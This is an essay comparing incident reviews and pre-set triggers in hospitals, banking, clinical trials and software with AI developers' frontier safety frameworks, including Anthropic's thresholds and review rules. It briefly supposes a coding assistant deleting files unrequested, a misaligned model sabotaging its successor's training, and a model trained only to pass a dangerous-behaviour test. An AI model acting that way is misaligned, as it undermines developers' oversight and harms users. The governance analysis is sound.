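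According to the Quartz article *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, some Etsy staff emailed colleagues, without waiting for a review, to explain what they had done wrong and warn others against repeating it. Google describes an engineer who released a change that unexpectedly took down a critical service, then reversed it so quickly that the outage lasted only four minutes. His peers gave him two bonuses, and an audience of thousands, including the company's founders, applauded him at a meeting in 2014. Such recognition is useful encouragement for anyone who may have to withdraw a product, though a withdrawal that turned out to be unnecessary would be harder to applaud.

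Both stories come from companies that are proud of their culture. Google reports from experience that blameless reviews lead to more reliable systems, but offers no comparison with teams that assign blame. Research on performance appraisal provides some indirect support. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli summarise it as showing that people rate performance less accurately when they know managers will base decisions on the ratings, and that employees who fear punishment share less information.

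Some practitioners think blamelessness goes too far. The software blog Stay SaaSy argues in *Blameful Post-Mortems* that "fault isn't a four letter word." If nobody is at fault, people may have less reason to take care, and a review may end with a list of improvements that nobody has to make. Allspaw replies that engineers are still "very much on the hook" for making the company safer, and should help design the fixes because they know most about the error. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment*, a report on one of his talks, uses the phrase "forward-looking accountability", which separates future duty from past conduct. This separation lets a blameless review name a decision owner.

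This separation is harder to maintain once a decision owner has missed a deadline. Suppose deletions by the coding assistant pass the threshold and the head of deployment lets the four hours run out. The next review will have to look back at a duty that was forward-looking when the company assigned it. Excusing the lapse may lead later owners to conclude that the deadline is optional, while punishing it automatically would give them a reason to dispute alerts and hide what they knew.

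The default action makes this problem less urgent, because the release system has already restored the previous version and users do not have to wait for a verdict. The reviewers can then find out whether the alert went to a phone that was switched off or whether the head of deployment saw it and chose to wait. If the head of deployment chose to wait, the argument for withholding consequences is weaker, because blamelessness helps to bring out facts that frightened people would hide, and here the log already contains the main fact. Allspaw allows for this distinction. He recognises a line between appropriate and inappropriate behaviour and relies on the people doing the work to help locate it.

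### How well after-action reviews work

The best measurements are of after-action reviews, or debriefs, which closely resemble postmortems. In these reviews, a team discusses a recent exercise or operation, typically asking what it expected to happen, what did happen, what went well and what it could improve. The practice began in the military and later spread to medicine and other fields.

In 2013, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies of debriefs. They counted a discussion as a debrief only if participants took an active part, aimed to improve rather than to judge, discussed specific events and drew on more than one source of information. The table shows the average effects on performance, measured in *d* as in the planning experiments.

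| Debriefs included | Samples | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 |
| All except the three with the largest effects | 43 | 0.54 |
| After simulated tasks | 40 | 0.70 |
| After real tasks | 6 | 0.56 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the overall result as an improvement of about 25%. That figure corresponds to a team going from outperforming 50% of teams without a debrief to outperforming 75%, not to making a quarter fewer mistakes. Still, the effect is large for discussions that averaged 18 minutes.

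The estimate has some weaknesses. Many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random, so better teams may have been more likely to hold them. The average effect was 1.07 for subjective ratings of performance but only 0.58 for objective measures.

A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur, published online in 2020, found a larger average effect of 0.79, according to Muñoz (2022). A summary for child welfare agencies, QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training. Reviews worked particularly well when participants had an objective record, such as a video, rather than relying on memory. The earlier meta-analysis, by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, found tentative signs that more structured debriefs work better, while Keiser and Arthur found that structure made no difference. Keiser and Arthur also found that teams did better when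 they led their own reviews, whereas individuals benefited from an expert leader.

These results are good evidence that people learn from discussing what they have just done. They are weaker evidence that postmortems work, because a postmortem is usually meant to change a system or a rule for people who may not have attended. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli measured performance, not the quality of written recommendations. They also excluded reviews meant to judge people, so their figures cannot show whether blameless reviews work better than ones that assign blame.

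Reviews of real operations may also produce less than reviews in training. For *An Analysis of Prehospital Trauma Registry After-Action Reviews in Afghanistan* (2021), an expert panel read after-action reviews of battlefield medical care and found that a substantial number recommended no improvements. The most common area for improvement in the other reviews was medical knowledge.

### What hospitals recommend

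Hospitals have a larger written record. Since 1997 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required a root cause analysis after the most serious accidents. In this kind of incident review, a small team works out what contributed to the accident and recommends changes.

Safety engineers rank such changes by how likely they are to work. Removing the hazard by design ranks highest, adding a physical guard comes next, and warning people ranks lowest. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, uses an action hierarchy that grades fixes as strong, intermediate (or medium) or weak. Suppose a nurse attaches a feeding tube to an intravenous line. A connector that does not fit intravenous lines would be a strong fix, a bedside checklist an intermediate one, and a reminder to all nurses a weak one.

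Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, applied this hierarchy to all the root cause analyses of the most serious accidents in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. The 227 reviews contained 1,137 recommendations, of which 8% were strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. In 72% of the reviews, the team made no strong recommendation. Kwok, Mah and Pang used the same hierarchy for 214 reviews from public hospitals in Hong Kong and graded 2% of recommendations as strong, 15% as medium and 82% as weak. Training and education accounted for 61%.

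*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 reviews written between 2001 and 2008 at one large American teaching hospital. Only 106 proposed any solutions, with an average of 4.7 each. The most common solutions were training (20%), changes to a process (just under 20%) and reinforcement of an existing policy (15%).

One of these reviews concerned a surgical sponge that staff left inside a patient. The review team concluded that the hospital's policy on counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence", attributed the accident to human error, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. The hospital reviewed every reported case, but staff continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the eight years.

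Practical limits probably explain some of the preference for training. The teams at this hospital had six to eight members, met once or twice, and had to finish within 30 to 60 days. Such a team can easily ask for a training session, but new equipment needs money and other departments' agreement. The method may also be at fault. Peerally and colleagues (2016) argue that the term "root cause" encourages reviewers to look for a single cause, and that techniques such as the "five whys", which involves repeatedly asking why each event happened, favour a simple chain of events over several interacting causes. Lunney and colleagues recommend the five whys to software engineers, so the same criticism may apply there.

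The grades are expert judgements about which fixes are likely to work, and none of these studies measured whether the fixes worked. Some of the difference between Victoria and Hong Kong may come from differences between the graders. The recurring surgical accidents are also hard to interpret, because the hospital performed 35,000 operations a year and there was no similar hospital with stronger fixes to compare it with. *Root cause analysis gone wrong* (Peerally and Dixon-Woods) concludes that it remains unclear whether root cause analysis improves patient safety.

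The hierarchy is nevertheless useful for judging triggers, because a precise rule can still be a weak fix. "The head of nursing must retrain all ward staff by 1 March" has an owner and a deadline, and an outsider could check it, but it depends on nurses remembering their training. Similarly, a trigger that exists only as a paragraph in a safety framework is a written policy, which somebody has to remember when the condition occurs. The invented trigger for the coding assistant would rank higher because it runs largely in software. Removing the assistant's ability to delete files without permission would be an even stronger fix, and would make most of the trigger unnecessary.

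### Whether anyone carries out the fixes

The hospital studies graded review teams' proposals but did not track what happened to them. *Reviewing recommendations of root cause analyses* (Middleton, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) came a little closer to doing so by asking 29 doctors and nurses in Sydney to assess 328 recommendations. Nurses were significantly more likely than doctors to rate them as measurable and achievable, so even clinicians who work together can disagree about whether a recommendation is practical.

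Lunney and colleagues report that, after thousands of postmortems at Google, the most common shortcoming is lack of follow-up, though they do not say what share of action items teams complete. On average, teams close high-priority items faster than low-priority ones. But among items still open, P1 items are almost as old as P3 items, which carry only a trivial risk. One plausible explanation is that teams do important work either soon or not at all, and that a high priority makes little difference once an item is in the backlog.

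Google's remedies are to report progress regularly, set a target time for closing items and have senior executives review the most important ones. Lunney and colleagues also tell owners to close items they will never have time for. This keeps the list realistic, but a closed item may not have been completed.

The incident-management consultancy Great Circle argues in *The incident metrics mirage* that if managers set a target for completing action items, people will write easy items instead of hard ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The consultancy offers no data, but the hospital figures show how large the problem could be, since Victoria's hospitals could have completed 92% of their recommendations without carrying out a single strong one.

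A company can reduce the temptation by reporting completion separately for each grade of the hierarchy, though this would give teams a reason to inflate the grades. It can also follow up after completion. Patient Safety Solutions' *Action Plan Strength in RCA's* (2012) recommends that hospitals check whether staff implemented each action, whether it worked and whether it had unintended consequences.

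Great Circle also suggests following well-run fire departments, which set targets for the steps they can control, such as how quickly a crew leaves the station after a call. They don't set a target for putting out the fire, because a burning warehouse takes longer than a burning bin. Triggers can work the same way. A trigger could reasonably give the head of deployment four hours to make a decision, but a four-hour limit on finding out why the assistant deletes files would encourage engineers to settle for the first plausible explanation.

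### Doubts about fixed actions

Some specialists question whether a review should end in a list of fixes. In their guide for facilitators, Allspaw and colleagues say that the goal is to learn and that a good debriefing need not produce any action items. After a painful incident, people feel an urge to act, and their changes can complicate the system or cause new kinds of accident. They warn against adding another graph to a crowded dashboard, for example, because each addition makes the important signals harder to pick out.

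*Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes research in which an observer spent three months with twelve engineers at a high-performing software company. In an industry survey for the same research, 91% of respondents said recording fixes was the core purpose of their reviews. At the observed company, teams identified their own fixes before the review meeting and could decide not to make them, for instance if they expected only small outages that they could repair quickly. The meetings focused on what each team had believed about the system and where those beliefs had conflicted.

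In one case, a security engineer had disabled some options in a shared software library, and another team's release caused an outage days later. The review showed that the security team did not know which versions of its library the rest of the company was using. The company began tracking the versions, and the security team began contacting colleagues who still used old ones. Reviewers who looked only for a way to fix the faulty release might have missed this wider problem.

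The observer followed only one company and did not measure whether its approach reduced outages, but there is other support for looking beyond single incidents. The same article notes that crew resource management, a major advance in aviation safety in the 1980s, came from looking for patterns across many accidents. Hibbert and colleagues suggest that hospitals might do better to analyse groups of similar incidents than to investigate each one from scratch.

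These doubts also apply to triggers, because a trigger commits a company to an action based on what it understood when it wrote the trigger. The two-day pause in Etsy's procedure partly addresses them by giving people time to understand the failure before they write the rule. A company can also base a trigger on several related incidents and revise it, under its rule for changes, when the system changes.

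Letting teams decline a fix is harder to defend at an AI developer. A software team can reasonably accept a few short outages if it can repair the damage and its own company bears much of the loss. Error budgets, described in the next section, set a limit on such failures in advance. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the developer cannot repair the damage, and most of the victims will have had no say in the decision to decline the fix.

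In a separate article on AI-written incident reviews, Great Circle argues that engineers learn mainly by reconstructing the incident together, and that they lose this benefit if a model writes the review for them. The consultancy would still use AI to collect messages, point out gaps in the timeline and find similar incidents. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it deserves serious attention from AI developers, who have such tools at hand and may be especially tempted to let them write the whole review.

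### Rare disasters

All these studies concern failures that are common enough to count. A large hospital can see within a few years whether staff are still leaving sponges in patients, but an AI developer cannot judge its reviews by the number of catastrophes that follow them. Suppose that each developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident every year, and that excellent reviews would halve it. Over five years, ten developers with ordinary reviews would have about a 60% chance of all avoiding a catastrophe, and ten with excellent reviews about a 78% chance. Five years without a catastrophe would be the more likely outcome in both cases, so it would be very weak evidence about the quality of the reviews.

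Near-misses are more frequent than accidents that hurt someone, and Patient Safety Solutions encourages hospitals to review both. A developer could also review cases in which a safeguard failed but no harm followed. However, near-misses and disasters may have different causes. A developer that reduces unrequested deletions by its coding assistant makes the assistant safer, but it may learn nothing about whether a future model could help someone make a biological weapon.

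A developer can at least test how its staff would respond. New engineers at Google do an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which colleagues re-enact an old incident and play the roles described in its postmortem. A similar drill could start with a simulated alert that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. It would show whether the alert reached the decision owner, whether the deputy knew what to do, and whether anyone made a decision in time.

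## Pre-set triggers in banking, clinical trials and software operations

Participants in the planning experiments lost almost nothing by keeping to their plans. Bank regulators, medical researchers and software engineers work with triggers that can close a bank, end a trial or delay a product, so their record is better evidence of what happens when obeying a trigger means a large loss. The table divides a typical rule from each field into the seven parts.

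| Part | US bank capital rules | Stopping a clinical trial early | Software error budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The bank's capital as a share of its assets | The gap in outcomes between treated patients and a comparison group | Failed user requests over the past four weeks |
| Threshold | A series of set ratios, the lowest at 2% | A statistical boundary, usually strictest at the start | For example, 1 request in 1,000 |
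| Action | From a recovery plan up to closure | End the trial | Halt new releases |
| Time limit | Generally 45 days for the plan and 90 days for closure | The next scheduled review of the data | At once, until errors fall |
| Decision owner | The bank's federal regulator | The trial's sponsor, on the advice of an independent committee | The service's team, with the chief technology officer settling disputes |
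| Default action | Closure, unless two agencies agree on an alternative | The trial continues | Releases stay frozen |
| Rule for changing the trigger | Congress amends the law, and regulators set most of the ratios | The sponsor amends the plan without seeing the results by group | A named approver signs the policy, which has a date for review |

### How the law treats a failing bank

After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many American savings institutions failed, critics faulted regulators for acting too late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar problem at banks. *Bank Supervision* (1991) covers 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks, but in about half the cases this did not restore capital or correct the underlying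 problem. GAO judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. It proposed a "tripwire" system, in which particular unsafe practices would require regulators to respond forcefully.

In December 1991, Congress passed a law that required regulators to respond, but it tied their responses mainly to one signal, the bank's capital. This scheme is called prompt corrective action. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold everything it had and paid its debts. Losses reduce capital first, and reach depositors or their insurer only once it is gone.

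The table lists the ratios in force in July 2026, from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, and the main consequences in the statute, from govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. The risk-based ratio gives riskier assets more weight. The table omits some other ratios that work the same way.

| Category | Total risk-based capital | Capital as a share of all assets | Main consequence |
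|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs a waiver to accept deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a recovery plan, limit its growth and stop paying dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | The regulator must also take at least one step from a list that includes forcing a share sale and dismissing directors |
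| Critically undercapitalized | – | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | The regulator must appoint a receiver within 90 days or justify an alternative |

The last row has an unusually careful rule for waivers. A regulator that wants an alternative to closing the bank must document why the alternative would work better and get the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays the depositors of failed banks. The waiver expires after 90 days unless the regulator makes the case again. The regulator must close the bank if it is still critically short of capital, on average, in the quarter that begins 270 days after it crossed the threshold. The only exception is for a bank that meets several tests of recovery and that the heads of both agencies certify as viable.

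The same law requires an incident review when a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million. The regulator's inspector general must report within six months on why the failure cost that much and how to prevent another such loss.

### The test of 2008

Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004 as the economy grew, so the rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that 569 banks became undercapitalized or worse between January 2006 and September 2010, and that 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without setting off the trigger. Of the 299 undercapitalized banks that did not fail, 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, and 30 had recovered.

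All 270 failures cost the fund money, although Congress had wanted to protect it. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% at banks that failed without setting off the trigger. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower where the rule had applied, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

This comparison may miss the rule's main benefit. GAO compared failed banks with other failed banks, but the FDIC told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds. A bank that survived for that reason would appear in neither group. Regulators also valued the 90-day deadline. It gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids, and it helped state officials who faced pressure to keep the bank open.

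### Capital as a lagging signal

A lagging signal changes only after the trouble it should warn of is well advanced. When borrowers stop paying, a bank's bad loans increase first, and its capital falls later, as the bank recognises the losses. Nearly half of the banks that failed had spent two or fewer quarters below the capital threshold. Bad loans gave much earlier warning. At the end of 2007, before most of the failures, they made up 3.2% of assets at banks that would later fail and 1.0% at comparable healthy banks.

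GAO took most of its warning signs from research published in the 1990s, before the bank failures it studied. This partly protects the analysis from hindsight bias, because the researchers could not have chosen signs to fit those failures. GAO devised one other measure itself, the concentration of a bank's loans in a few sectors, so the result for that measure deserves more caution.

Regulators already had early signals of trouble at many of the banks that failed, but they did not have to respond until a later signal, so better signals would not have been enough. Among 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list within the previous two years, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action other than prompt corrective action until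 the last 180 days before they failed.

Congress originally wanted compulsory early signals too, so the 1991 law called for numerical standards for the quality of a bank's assets and for its earnings. A 1994 amendment gave regulators considerable flexibility over how and when to use these standards, which in the terms used here turned a trigger back into something close to a resolution. GAO later found that regulators seldom used them.

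The same weakness contributed to two large bank failures in March 2023. GAO's *After 2023 bank failures, here's our roadmap* reports that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had strong capital measures in 2022 and that their collapse may cost the deposit insurance fund $22.5 billion. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) criticises the Federal Reserve for telling examiners to consider how many concerns about a bank were still open without setting a number at which to act. Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many concerns as the average bank in its supervisory group. Examiners began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finalised it when the bank failed eight months later.

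Federal Reserve officials replied that more specific criteria could leave examiners too little room to deal with new kinds of risk. GAO had acknowledged in 2011 that a low threshold catches most troubled banks but also forces costly intervention in healthy ones. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring only a modest step at the early signal, such as a written decision within 30 days, and reserving closure for the later one.

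Regulators have been slow to adopt such rules. According to GAO, Congress had not acted on the agency's proposal for non-capital triggers by February 2026, and the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its criteria in August. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that two other regulators have since raised the threshold for formally criticizing a bank.

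### Backdated money at IndyMac

IndyMac, a Californian savings bank, shows how a bank can evade a precise threshold with its regulator's help. On 9 May 2008 its parent company contributed $18 million of capital, and IndyMac counted the money in its accounts for the quarter that had ended on 31 March. Without it, IndyMac's capital ratio would have been 9.98%, according to American Banker's *OTS Official Suspended for IndyMac Backdating*. The bank needed 10% to count as well capitalized and to keep accepting deposits through brokers without a waiver. It held $6.3 billion of such deposits that month.

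Treasury OIG's *Safety and Soundness* (2009) confirms that a regional director at the Office of Thrift Supervision, IndyMac's regulator, had authorised the backdating. The FDIC would have decided on the waiver, but it learned the truth only after the bank closed on 11 July, according to ProPublica's *IndyMac exposes rift between regulators*. An auditor's note of a telephone call brought the case to light.

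The inspector general also examined five other savings institutions that had backdated capital. A senior official had directed the backdating in one case. In another, the institution backdated the capital despite the regulator's objection, and the regulator let the false date stand. Only one of the six had to correct its accounts. The head of the Office of Thrift Supervision called the $18 million a relatively small factor in IndyMac's failure, which is plausible because the bank was two months from closure. Even so, the decision owner had helped a bank avoid the trigger just when it would have applied.

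### When to stop a clinical trial

In a clinical trial, researchers usually assign patients at random to a treatment group or a comparison group. If one group is clearly doing better, continuing the trial denies the other patients the better option. But researchers who check too often will eventually see a difference that is only luck. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing the usual statistical test if researchers apply it once. If they apply it at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first success, the chance rises to about 14%.

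A stopping boundary deals with this problem by setting a stricter threshold for each early look at the data. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used version in 1979. It requires very strong evidence at first and relaxes towards the usual standard by the end of the trial. The simpler Haybittle-Peto rule uses the same very strict threshold for every early look, commonly a result that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 trials of a useless drug.

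The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 heart attack survivors. It used an O'Brien-Fleming boundary with seven planned looks at the data. The table shows the difference in deaths at each look in standard errors, which measure how far a result lies from what chance alone would be expected to produce. In a trial with a single look, a difference of 1.96 standard errors would be enough.

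| Look | Result | Needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | 5.46 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 2.44 |
| 6 | 2.82 | 2.23 |
| 7 (planned) | – | 2.06 |

The trial's results crossed the boundary at the sixth look, in October 1981, and the trial stopped nine months early. By then 7.2% of patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% of those on placebo. If the researchers had applied the single-look standard at every look, they would have stopped at the second, with much weaker evidence.

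A data monitoring committee usually examines these results. Its members are doctors, statisticians and other specialists who do not run the trial. They can see how each group is doing, which the sponsor and the treating doctors normally cannot. The committee recommends whether to stop the trial, and the sponsor decides. Committees treat a boundary as a guide rather than an automatic rule, because they also have to consider side effects, the quality of the data and results from other trials.

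Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overstate it, because a trial is most likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance has temporarily exaggerated the effect. In a 2010 review in the medical journal JAMA, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 such trials with 424 trials of the same questions that did not stop early. The relative risk of a bad outcome was on average 29% lower in the trials that stopped early. If the other trials showed a treatment cutting a risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with few deaths or other recorded events, and it persisted even in trials with a formal stopping rule. Some statisticians objected to the comparison because trials that run to the end are partly those in which chance did not favour the treatment.

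AI developers face the same statistical problem whenever they test a model repeatedly. A score that has just crossed a threshold is likely to be somewhat too high, so a second test will often produce a lower score. A manager who wants to release the model could present the lower score as proof of a false alarm. The developer should therefore decide in advance how many tests to run and how to combine the results.

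A developer should not copy the O'Brien-Fleming thresholds, however. They make it hard to stop a trial early because a premature claim of benefit can mislead doctors for years. Trial designers often accept weaker evidence when stopping for harm, and a developer has the same reason to do so.

### Error budgets

Software teams use an error budget to decide when to stop adding features and work on reliability. The team first sets a target, called a service level objective, for the share of requests that the service should handle correctly. The budget is the failure that the target allows:

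> error budget = 100% − target

With a target of 99.9%, the budget is 0.1%. A service that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks can have 1,000 errors. If a service measures its reliability in minutes, the budget is 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month, or about 43 minutes of complete outage. Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* gives the same figure.

Google's published example, by Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, is for an imaginary online game. It attaches these consequences to the budget:

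- If the service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until it is back within its target. Security fixes and the most urgent repairs are exempt.
- If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem with at least one top-priority action item. In the example above, that would be more than 200 errors.
- If one type of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must include a top-priority fix in its plan for the next quarter.
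- If people disagree about the calculation or the required action, the chief technology officer decides.

The policy is due for review about a year after its approval. Thurgood also stresses that a freeze is meant to let the team concentrate on reliability, not to punish it. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a last resort, although it names new releases as one of the main causes of outages at Google.

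Another example from Google engineers is more lenient. In *Applying the Escalation Policy*, Tipton and Bramley (2018) imagine a service with a 99.9% target on which half of all requests fail for an hour. That hour uses 70% of the 30-day budget, and routine errors use up the rest. Releases still continue if engineers have found the cause and think a repeat unlikely, whereas Thurgood's policy would freeze them. Tipton and Bramley chose this rule to favour development speed.

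Both policies are illustrations, and neither includes data on how often real teams freeze releases or find a reason not to. They are evidence of how experienced engineers would design such a trigger, but not of whether teams would follow it when a large customer is waiting for a feature.

### Comparing the three fields

All three fields have trouble with lagging signals. In another of Tipton and Bramley's scenarios, a faulty release raises errors to 0.15%, and the team spends more than two weeks pursuing the wrong explanation. By day 16, so many other changes have followed the faulty one that the team can no longer simply restore the old version, but the freeze doesn't begin until day 20. A trigger can therefore fire while the service is still running but too late for the simplest fix.

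Early warning signs can also mislead. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. In 1989 the researchers stopped two of the drugs because more patients were dying on them than on placebo. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by training a model until it passes a test for dangerous behaviour, without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

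Decision owners are most independent in clinical trials. The committee has no product to sell and is the only party that sees the results by group, but it can only advise. A bank regulator has far more power, but may be reluctant to admit that a bank it supervised is failing. The FDIC is a useful second decision-maker because delay costs its own fund money. Software teams have the least independence. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends giving the owner of the reliability target the power to trade reliability against new features. In a large organisation, this is normally the product manager, who has an interest in the next release.

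The rules for exceptions differ too. A bank's waiver needs a written reason and a second agency's consent, and it expires. Thurgood's policy lists some exceptions in advance, but the chief technology officer can settle a dispute without giving a written reason or setting an end date.

IndyMac gamed its trigger by changing the date on its data. Sponsors of clinical trials find manipulation harder because they do not normally see results by group while the trial is running. A software team could classify errors as harmless, so Thurgood requires work on reliability if misclassified errors have hidden a missed target. A team could also relax the target. Lowering it from 99.9% to 99.5% would raise the error budget from 1,000 to 5,000 without improving the service.

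### What AI developers could copy

The expiring waiver is the easiest feature to adopt. A developer's framework could let the decision owner keep a model in use after it crosses a threshold, but only with a written reason, a second signature from outside the product's chain of command, and an end date after which the default action applies. The developer could also freeze the data used to judge a threshold when the measurement is taken, so that nobody can add a more favourable result later. And it could require a limited action, such as extra testing within a week, after an early, uncertain signal, and withdrawal after a later, clearer one.

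A developer could also borrow from monitoring committees and give the results of its most important tests to a group with no stake in the release before the product team sees them. Tipton and Bramley recommend trying out a policy on hypothetical cases before adopting it, which would take a developer only a few afternoons. One of these cases should be a result just short of the threshold, like IndyMac's 9.98%.

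Other features depend on an outside authority. A regulator can close a bank against its owners' wishes, and neither the regulator nor the owners can repeal the law that requires the closure. A safety committee inside a company works for the executives it may have to overrule, and they can usually change its rules or members. The FDIC's role is also hard to reproduce inside a company, because no department there pays for harm to the public as the FDIC pays for a failed bank.

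Error budgets and stopping boundaries also need many similar events. A developer can set a budget for unrequested deletions by a coding assistant and adjust it each quarter, but it cannot do the same for rare disasters. GAO had 295 bank failures to check when it found that capital was a lagging indicator, but a developer that sets a threshold for a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities has no comparable record to check it against.

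## What published frontier safety frameworks commit developers to

AI developers have no record of past disasters to check against, so they have written their frameworks around abilities they expect to be dangerous. The current frameworks are fairly specific about those abilities and about which executives make the final decision. They set few deadlines for protective action and rarely cover what happens if nobody decides in time.

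Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its fourth revision since a complete rewrite in February. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, from 17 April. The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to be version 2, from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, but the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November don't include one. METR lists nine other developers with frameworks, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

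### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's most important threshold concerns models that could take over AI research. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and several of the policy's strongest promises apply only to highly capable models. Either of two conditions is enough:

1. Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
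2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research.

The second condition is that Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster acceleration.

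Doubling is a bigger step than it sounds, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

> normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold improvement
>
> year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement

The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown from another cause. Suppose that a chip shortage would have cut progress from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, and that AI systems doing research bring it back up to 9. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without it (two threefold gains a year instead of one), but progress is no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall pace is a weaker sign of that.

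The reasoning is defensible, but the threshold can't be observed directly. Even with every company record, an outsider would have to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. The students in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment had the same difficulty. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also suggests that adding earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter consequences may make sense, but it has not yet added any. This suggestion is close to what GAO wanted for banks.

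### Compulsory outside review

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. An outside organisation must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that the public version omits so much that a reader could not tell whether to agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted.

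Anthropic does not require outside review of a report on a highly capable model if the report is published without significant redactions. A reader could easily miss this limit because Anthropic's summary of planned protections lists outside review for these models without mentioning redactions, though a footnote describes the summary as only an overview of commitments made elsewhere. The Trust can request a public or private review of any report, even when the rule does not require one.

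Once the rule applies, Anthropic must send the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and it asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved must not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed and may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information.

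The rule is weaker because the outside review comes after the main decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, and any plans that depend on it, before it goes to the board. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. Even then, an unfavourable review would not oblige anyone to change course. It would have an effect only if it embarrassed the company or if staff or trustees took it seriously.

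### The 30-day rule for internal models

Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, so a rule that applies only at release can take effect too late. Anthropic therefore commits to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from automated research or from misalignment in high-stakes work, and that these risks significantly exceed those Anthropic has already analysed publicly. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor.

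The 30 days start at the determination, but the policy sets no deadline for making one. If staff started using a model on 1 March and reached the determination on 1 June, the analysis would be due on 1 July, four months after the risk began. The next Risk Report must look back at such cases and discuss whether the decision to use the model still appears reasonable. The regular reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research, a requirement that leaves less room for judgement.

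### Who decides at Anthropic

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about developing and deploying models, interprets unclear passages in the policy and checks major contracts against it. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust normally learn of that decision afterwards.

The board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by "marginal risk", the argument that its own models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create. Requiring both approvals is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure would find this argument the most convenient.

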